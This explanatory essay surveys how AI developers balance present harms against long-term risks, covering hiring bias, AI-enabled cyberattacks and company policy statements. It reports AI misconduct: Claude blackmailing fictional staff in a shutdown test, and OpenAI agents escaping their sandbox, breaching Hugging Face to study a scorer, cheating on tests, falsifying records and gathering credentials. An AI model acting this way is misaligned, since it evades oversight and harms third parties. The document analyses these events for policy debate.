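# How AI developers should balance near-term and long-term risks when setting guardrails

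## What guardrails are, and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), a guardrail is any rule or safeguard that limits what an AI system does, who may use it, or how its developer builds and releases it. Much of the argument about guardrails concerns the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their current systems already do some harm, and their future systems may do much more. Since 2023, people have publicly disputed how a company should divide its effort between present and future harms. The dispute is harder to follow because people use its main labels, "near-term" and "long-term", in several senses.

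### Four levels of guardrail

A developer can build a guardrail into the model's trained behaviour. A raw language model will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to make a poison. Developers change this with further training, in which people compare the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that this is useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. When a model declines to explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical, it is usually because of this training.

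Access and use rules apply to the people who use a model, not to the model itself. The company sets terms, looks for breaches and closes accounts. For example, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The drawback of a ban is that it comes after someone has noticed the misuse.

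Other guardrails limit development itself, through security against theft of the model, testing before release, and delay. The most famous proposal for delay is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies also set their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them.

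The remaining level is law. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). A company can't drop a statutory requirement when it becomes inconvenient, as it can with a voluntary guardrail, but statutes are slower to write and harder to correct.

### Four questions behind two labels

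A near-term risk is a harm that existing systems cause or could cause soon. If the harm is already well documented, "present harm" is the plainer term. A long-term risk is a harm expected from systems more capable than today's, even if those systems are only a few years away. Discussions of long-term risk tend to focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large economic damage, though each law or company policy sets its own threshold. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

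Those definitions sort risks mainly by the capability of the system. Ordinary usage is looser. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions that researchers had offered and found four questions tangled together:

- How capable is the AI system that does the harm?
- When does the harm reach people?
- How certain and well understood is it?
- How severe is it, and how many people does it touch?

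Each question has a range of answers, with no natural line between "near" and "long". One 2017 career guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone examined defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already facing, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. A problem can meet both definitions or neither. This makes it easy to overlook the lasting effects of today's systems, such as whether biased software now in use could entrench inequality for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because neither camp saw them as its own.

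The confusion also makes people talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

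They suspect that the camps disagree most deeply over whether to prioritize certain risks or severe ones. People who focus on the worst possible outcomes have to accept speculation, while those who want firm evidence end up working on problems that are already visible and often smaller. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the second position when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Moral views also matter, such as whether people owe more to those alive now or to the worst off, as do beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

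Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers in AI safety often use the term to mean work on catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They would prefer it to cover any effort to reduce harm from AI, with each project judged on its merits. How the term is defined influences whom governments treat as experts and which work gets funding.

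### Biased hiring software

Hiring software is a standard example of a near-term risk, and the label fits in terms of capability, because such software can discriminate without anything like a frontier model. Amazon's engineers began building programs to review job applicants' résumés in 2014. By 2015 the company had realised that its system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The program had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college. Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because nobody could be sure it would not discriminate in some other way, as Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* recounts.

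The harm also arrives quickly, in the form of a lost interview or a lower salary, but it is less certain than often assumed. Gao and colleagues had fourteen language models play a hiring manager and decide whether to call back candidates whose profiles were identical except for the name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, a wider gap than the 1.6 points that economists had measured among human recruiters at large American firms. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant gap or favored candidates with distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The pattern for men and women was much the same.

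*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when it asked five models to estimate salaries. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Part of this gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic". Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. It is therefore well established that signs of who the applicant is can change a model's judgement, but which group is disadvantaged depends on the model and on what the employer asks it. Both experiments were simulations with general-purpose models rather than tests of commercial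 hiring products handling real applicants.

The biggest American lawsuit over bias in AI hiring software has not settled whether real products discriminate either, as there has been no finding of bias so far. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of the case. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group, arguing that for most members there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

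A slight bias in a widely used product can do more total damage than a prejudiced manager, and it can do so for years before anyone makes the comparison that would reveal it. People usually assume the harm is small, but one applicant may lose a few percent of salary or the job itself. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company itself says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants.

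### AI help with cyberattacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) forecast how criminals and states might use AI to cause harm, including through cyberattacks. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and OpenAI. At the time, AI help with serious hacking was a long-term risk by almost any definition, because it required better systems than existed, it lay in the future, and its course was uncertain.

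In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial companies and government bodies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

The campaign was one of a growing number of reported attacks involving AI. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker, lists 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. These are counts of published reports, and only about half have the tracker's top grade of evidence, so some of the growth must reflect closer attention. The change in the kind of attack is harder to explain that way. The AI carried out attack work itself, with or without some human direction, in none of the 27 attacks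 from 2024 but in 79 of the 177 from 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar view in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), whose headline said that "agentic" threats, those in which AI systems act with some independence, had crossed a significant threshold.

In capability, timing and certainty, cyberattacks have gone from a long-term risk to a near-term one in under nine years. Whether they have done so in severity is still open, because espionage against 30 organisations is serious but far from a catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he saw cyberattacks as the greatest risk computers pose, referring to attacks that damage or take over critical infrastructure. An AI-run attack on that scale is still a forecast. Less severe cyberattacks are therefore a present harm and the most severe are a long-term risk,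 and a company that treated them all as one or the other would plan badly for the rest.

Progress in AI also affects the two cases differently. More capable models are better at hacking. In the hiring callback experiment, the direction of the bias changed in newer models. A developer cannot assume that a present harm will either fade or grow as its models improve.

### Why a developer has to choose

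A company has limited staff, computing power and time before release to address the risks it worries about. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that worry is "in infinite supply", whereas funding and attention are limited. Keita and colleagues designed their hiring study around 1,490,400 requests to the models, and it covered only one use of AI and did not examine hacking. Extra testing can also delay a release, and a competitor may launch first. Legislators will pass a limited number of AI laws, and a lobbying team that pushes for one kind has less time to push for another.

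Money would not entirely solve the problem, because a guardrail often addresses only one kind of risk. A bias audit does not reveal whether a model can help somebody break into a bank, and banning a hacker's account does not protect a job applicant from bias. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause did not extend to "systems that have already been placed in the market", so hiring tools already on sale would have kept running as before. Some guardrails do serve more than one purpose. Preference training, for example, can discourage both insults and dangerous instructions. People disagree about how far this overlap extends.

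Some organizations have said whether they would put near-term or long-term risks first. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI wanted to reserve the strictest rules for systems far stronger than those of the day. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) instead advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks. That advice rested partly on a belief that AI progress had slowed and that threatening systems were remote, a belief that progress since then has undercut. Its point about limited resources does not depend on that belief.

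### The public dispute of 2023

The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. The pause letter, published in March, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop on their own. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

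Critics objected that both texts overlooked people AI was already harming. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the pause letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", and listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The letter had cited their earlier paper in support. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

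Taken literally, the charge is too strong. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and it asked for watermarks on synthetic media (which Gebru and colleagues welcomed) and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address harms "already being felt across the world". But the critics were right about emphasis. The letter's only demand with a deadline concerned models that did not yet exist, and the only AI risk in the May statement was extinction. Their complaint has since become the distraction argument, the claim that attention to long-term AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms.

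## What AI companies say about present and future risks

Company heads signed the extinction statement of May 2023, but only longer company documents show what they thought of the systems they were already selling. OpenAI's documents are the best for tracing a change, because the company has returned to the subject several times. Its policy for "today's" systems stayed almost the same until the summer of 2026, although the systems themselves had changed enormously.

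### OpenAI's view of "today's" systems

*Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, came out eight days before the extinction statement. It said that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It proposed that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power be subject to an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would focus on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

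OpenAI did not want licences or audits of this kind for systems below the threshold. It acknowledged that existing systems had risks, but considered them "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society's likely ways of handling them were appropriate. It argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the systems that concerned it. The comparison with internet technologies offered less reassurance to anyone who thought society had handled social media badly. OpenAI also never specified the threshold, so nobody could use the post to tell whether a particular model was ordinary internet technology or needed inspection.

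OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said that in a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour. It said some systems could beat the smartest people in very hard intellectual competitions and were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. OpenAI still wanted most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of present technology to face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and it opposed separate rules in each of the fifty states.

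OpenAI described two views of AI. In the first, AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press, so society will have time to adapt and conventional policy should work. In the second, superintelligence spreads faster than anything before it, typical regulation probably won't achieve much, and companies will have to work closely with several governments, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI did not choose between the two. It called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic", said that nobody should deploy one without being able to control it, and raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as self-improving systems came closer.

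OpenAI had therefore extended its exemption for present systems as those systems became more capable. It may have done so in good faith, since it had two and a half more years of experience with released models, and none had caused a catastrophe. But a company that always treats the current level of capability as safe has no way to notice when its systems have passed the safe level. In the same month that OpenAI proposed minimal new burdens, Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign in which its coding tool had carried out most of the work.

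*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Most of the text is about access and benefits. It discusses danger mainly under resilience, where the examples are very capable models that make it easier to create a new pathogen and models that are getting better at hacking. Altman mostly proposes defences for society as a whole, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the rapid use of AI to secure critical infrastructure, though he adds that OpenAI must also make its systems safe. He promises both to prevent catastrophic harm and to minimise "local harms", but does not say how the company would divide its effort between them.

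Altman also discussed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to temporarily withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry" but said it led the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can adjust before the next. That is a fair lesson from a model as weak as GPT-2, but under iterative deployment a company learns about a danger partly by releasing the thing that may cause it, which becomes more worrying as the possible mistakes get bigger. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

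Six weeks later the tone was more cautious. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything "would be dangerous" and asked for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. In autumn 2025 OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, 2026). Altman and Pachocki now expected only that AI might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by then, together with people.

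The larger change came in August, after OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Nine months earlier, the company had described loss of control only as a risk of superintelligence and wanted today's technology to spread everywhere. In early September, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that his appeal appeared the same weekend as an OpenAI post about how AI was speeding up the company's research.

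### Amodei's five kinds of risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a much fuller account of the dangers in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with the level of AI that worries him. This "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He then imagines the adviser to a government that learns of a new country with 50 million such geniuses, and lists what the adviser should fear:

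- Autonomy risks, in which the AI systems themselves act against people.
- Misuse for destruction, in which terrorists or disturbed individuals use AI to kill on a large scale.
- Misuse for seizing power. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own.
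- Economic disruption, through mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth.
- Indirect effects, a catch-all for whatever goes wrong when science and daily life change very fast.

In discussing AI autonomy, Amodei disagrees with people who think a model trained to follow instructions has no source of dangerous impulses. He says models already deceive, cheat and develop obsessions. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic's model Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible.

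The other camp expects that advanced AI will almost inevitably seek power. It argues that a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will apply that lesson outside training. Amodei thinks this camp mistakes a loose conceptual argument for proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

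He believes, more modestly, that training produces strange behaviour nobody intended, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that it will be able to do more damage as models become more capable. Testing before release may not catch this behaviour, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of its tests.

He argues that someone able to release a plague today is probably a trained virologist with a career to lose, while the people who would like to kill at random mostly lack the skill. An AI that walks an amateur through each step would give such people the ability they lack. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company responded with stronger safeguards, including a filter that blocks dangerous biological answers and accounts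 for close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that a model could help with an attack without anyone using it for one. The work would take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the combined risk across millions of people over several years is too large to leave to luck.

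He gives less attention to present harms and treats them largely as evidence about future ones. None of his five risk categories centers on a harm like biased hiring. He accuses some companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualization of children in current models, but he raises it as a reason to doubt that they will manage autonomy risks later. He treats chatbot-related delusions and suicides as "early hints" of what more powerful systems could do to people. On jobs, he predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar work within one to five years, while agreeing that it is probably not displacing jobs yet. This is a defensible way to forecast, but it would offer little comfort to parents whose children have already been harmed.

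The policy requests were milder than the warnings. Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and to add narrow rules as evidence built up. He also wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. Otherwise he considered "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

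### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Leaders at several other developers have backed outside control in more general terms. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects statements from around 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had backed the direction of Amodei's September essay. Meta does not appear in the column.

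As VandeHei and Allen report them, these remarks do not describe what present models can do or at what point they would become too dangerous. Supporting human control in principle also commits a company to very little. But on the same day, Amodei suggested letting the American government block training or releases, and Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. If enacted, these proposals would bind the companies that made them.

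OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough detail for a closer comparison:

| Company and date | What its current models can do | What it fears next | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Create risks like those of other internet technologies | Superintelligence, with a possible existential risk | International inspection above a threshold, no licences or audits below it |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Superintelligence and self-improving AI | Shared standards among leading labs, minimal new rules for present systems |
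| Anthropic, January 2026 | Write nearly all the code for some engineers, and perhaps give real help with biological weapons | Powerful AI within a few years, causing any of five kinds of harm | Transparency laws first, narrow rules later, no advanced chips for China |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, if safeguards are missing | Loss of control, and attackers with equally capable models | Safeguards that stay ahead of capability, with slower progress if necessary |

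### Dates, benefits and inevitability

The companies give dates for what AI will be able to do more readily than for what might go wrong. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It gave no date for when the field might need to slow down, saying only "as we get closer". Altman likewise wrote of unspecified "periods in the future" when the company might have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

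No one can ever disprove a warning without a date, and a safety team can't plan its work around one, but a made-up date would be worse. Amodei takes a greater risk of being proved wrong, since anyone can check in 2031 whether half of entry-level office jobs have gone. Even he hedges his main forecast, that powerful AI could come in a year or two, by saying it might take considerably longer.

AI companies pair nearly every warning with a promise of benefits. Altman and Pachocki begin by describing how electricity brought light at night, refrigeration and radio to a rural American town in the 1920s, before they mention any risk. Amodei devoted an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, to the good that AI could do, and he suggests that economies might grow by 10–20% a year.

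In 2023 OpenAI gave two reasons for building such a dangerous technology. It said the result would be a much better world, and that preventing it would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Amodei believes much the same, and adds that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. Anyone who accepts that the technology will improve the world and can't practically be stopped is left to discuss only which guardrails to set. The second premise is weaker, because the companies themselves have since asked for ways to slow the technology.

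### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic instead gave a few major technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In his January essay, Amodei had ranked hacking as a lesser risk than biology, partly because he hoped defenders could keep up with hackers.

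Some people suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were exaggerated, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence. The answer depends on the part of hacking in question. After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker must write an exploit, the code that turns the flaw into a way in. Epoch AI found a large and real jump in writing exploits, with Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

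Reports of new flaws rose sharply under Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the model's skill and how much from the money. Anthropic was right that something had changed, but the evidence was weaker for a gain in finding flaws to repair, which Project Glasswing was meant to speed up.

In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

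AI hacking capabilities also kept advancing after the restriction. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged slightly better at hacking than the restricted model. Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies believed nobody could keep such capabilities from malicious actors any longer. If that is right, withholding a dangerous model gives defenders some months to repair their software, and a company that withholds one should plan for what happens after that.

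### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to see what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, but the agents found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July in a post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Five weeks later it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

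OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

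The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because the test was faulty. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

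Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and then joined it. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, although in about 7% of the transcripts they experimented on a small scale with falsifying their own records.

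This looks much like the modest version of Amodei's fear, in which training produces persistent, harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that AI will inevitably seek power. But OpenAI also noticed some agents setting aside their own tasks to obtain access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is what one would expect if the power-seeking argument were right.

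The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing removed was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

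OpenAI is the main source of information about its own mistakes. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it applies for ordinary ChatGPT users, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

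OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI presents the incident as a sign of what the whole industry will soon face. The same facts also support a less flattering interpretation, that OpenAI had precautions but had not switched them on.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding information from investigators. Some facts are in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control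 from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI said that its own security alert started the investigation on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How alarming that is depends on what counts as losing control. In July the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, but staff could stop the tests once they understood what was happening. A loss of control that people can end once they notice it is much less serious than one that nobody can end, provided that they notice in time.

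Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it hurts children and coaches people to kill themselves. Those cases concern a product on sale to the public, whereas OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

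## The case for guardrails now, with details to follow

By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding limits on their own companies' work, although neither had settled exactly what the limits should require. Legislators usually work out the details of a rule before they pass it, but people who want guardrails now think that order is a mistake for AI. Someone can reject one of their reasons and still accept the others.

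### Slow laws and fast models

Laws take years to pass, whereas AI changes within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that four years earlier, AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If Congress starts work on a law only when a danger is obvious, it will pass the law after companies have replaced the dangerous models with stronger ones.

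American politics gives this argument some support. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and want to regulate AI. But Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. If Cohen is right, a federal law is unlikely before 2029, six years after the company heads signed the extinction statement.

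This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't help legislators decide what to put in the law. It also has a drawback, since a legislature that is slow to pass a rule will be slow to fix it. Advocates can avoid this problem by proposing a statute that sets a duty and lets an agency fill in the numbers, which is roughly what "details to follow" would mean in practice. In November, for instance, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could later lengthen.

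### Steering before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Before a town builds its suburbs, it can easily decide how much space to give cars, but it has no traffic jams to learn from yet.

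The second half of the problem is extreme in AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone. A rule against publishing a model's weights is therefore useful only if it exists before they are released.

The dilemma doesn't show whether regulating too early is worse than regulating too late, though. Amodei lists it among the reasons he was cautious about regulation in 2023 and 2024, along with Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. This advice supports early rules that are light and easy to repeal. It gives much less support to an early rule that creates a large bureaucracy, since the bureaucracy may become as hard to change as the technology.

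The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, applied similar reasoning to AI in its first edition, published in January 2025. It used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI capabilities advance faster than research on their risks. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives, or it may be too late for any measure to work.

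Collingridge was concerned with how hard a technology is to change, while the evidence dilemma is more about how quickly knowledge goes out of date. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute sharply shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking capabilities take to double only three months after making the earlier estimate. An official who had planned around the earlier figure would have been wrong even if their reasoning was sound.

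Bengio and his colleagues pointed to two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both approaches let people adopt a rule before they know the facts that will trigger it.

### Paying for options

Some early rules are useful mainly because they make later ones possible. Amodei says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, long focused on such measures, including transparency laws, limits on chip exports, and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. A government can lift restrictions on chip sales later, but it can't get back chips that have already been sold.

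The same idea attracted unusually wide support inside the industry in July 2026, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. He counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

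An employee who doubts that AI will ever need slowing can still sign such a letter in good conscience, as a precaution. But the option to slow AI development is of little use unless somebody is able and willing to use it. A government would need to know which companies are training which models, have the legal power to intervene, and have some idea of when to use that power. A transparency law meets only the first of these needs.

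### Why one careful company is not enough

Suppose two companies are about to release equally risky models, and one waits three months to improve its safeguards. It loses customers, and the public still faces the risk from the other company's model. Both companies might prefer that everyone wait, but each does better by releasing its model now, whatever the other does. If a law required both to take the same care, neither would lose customers to the other by doing so.

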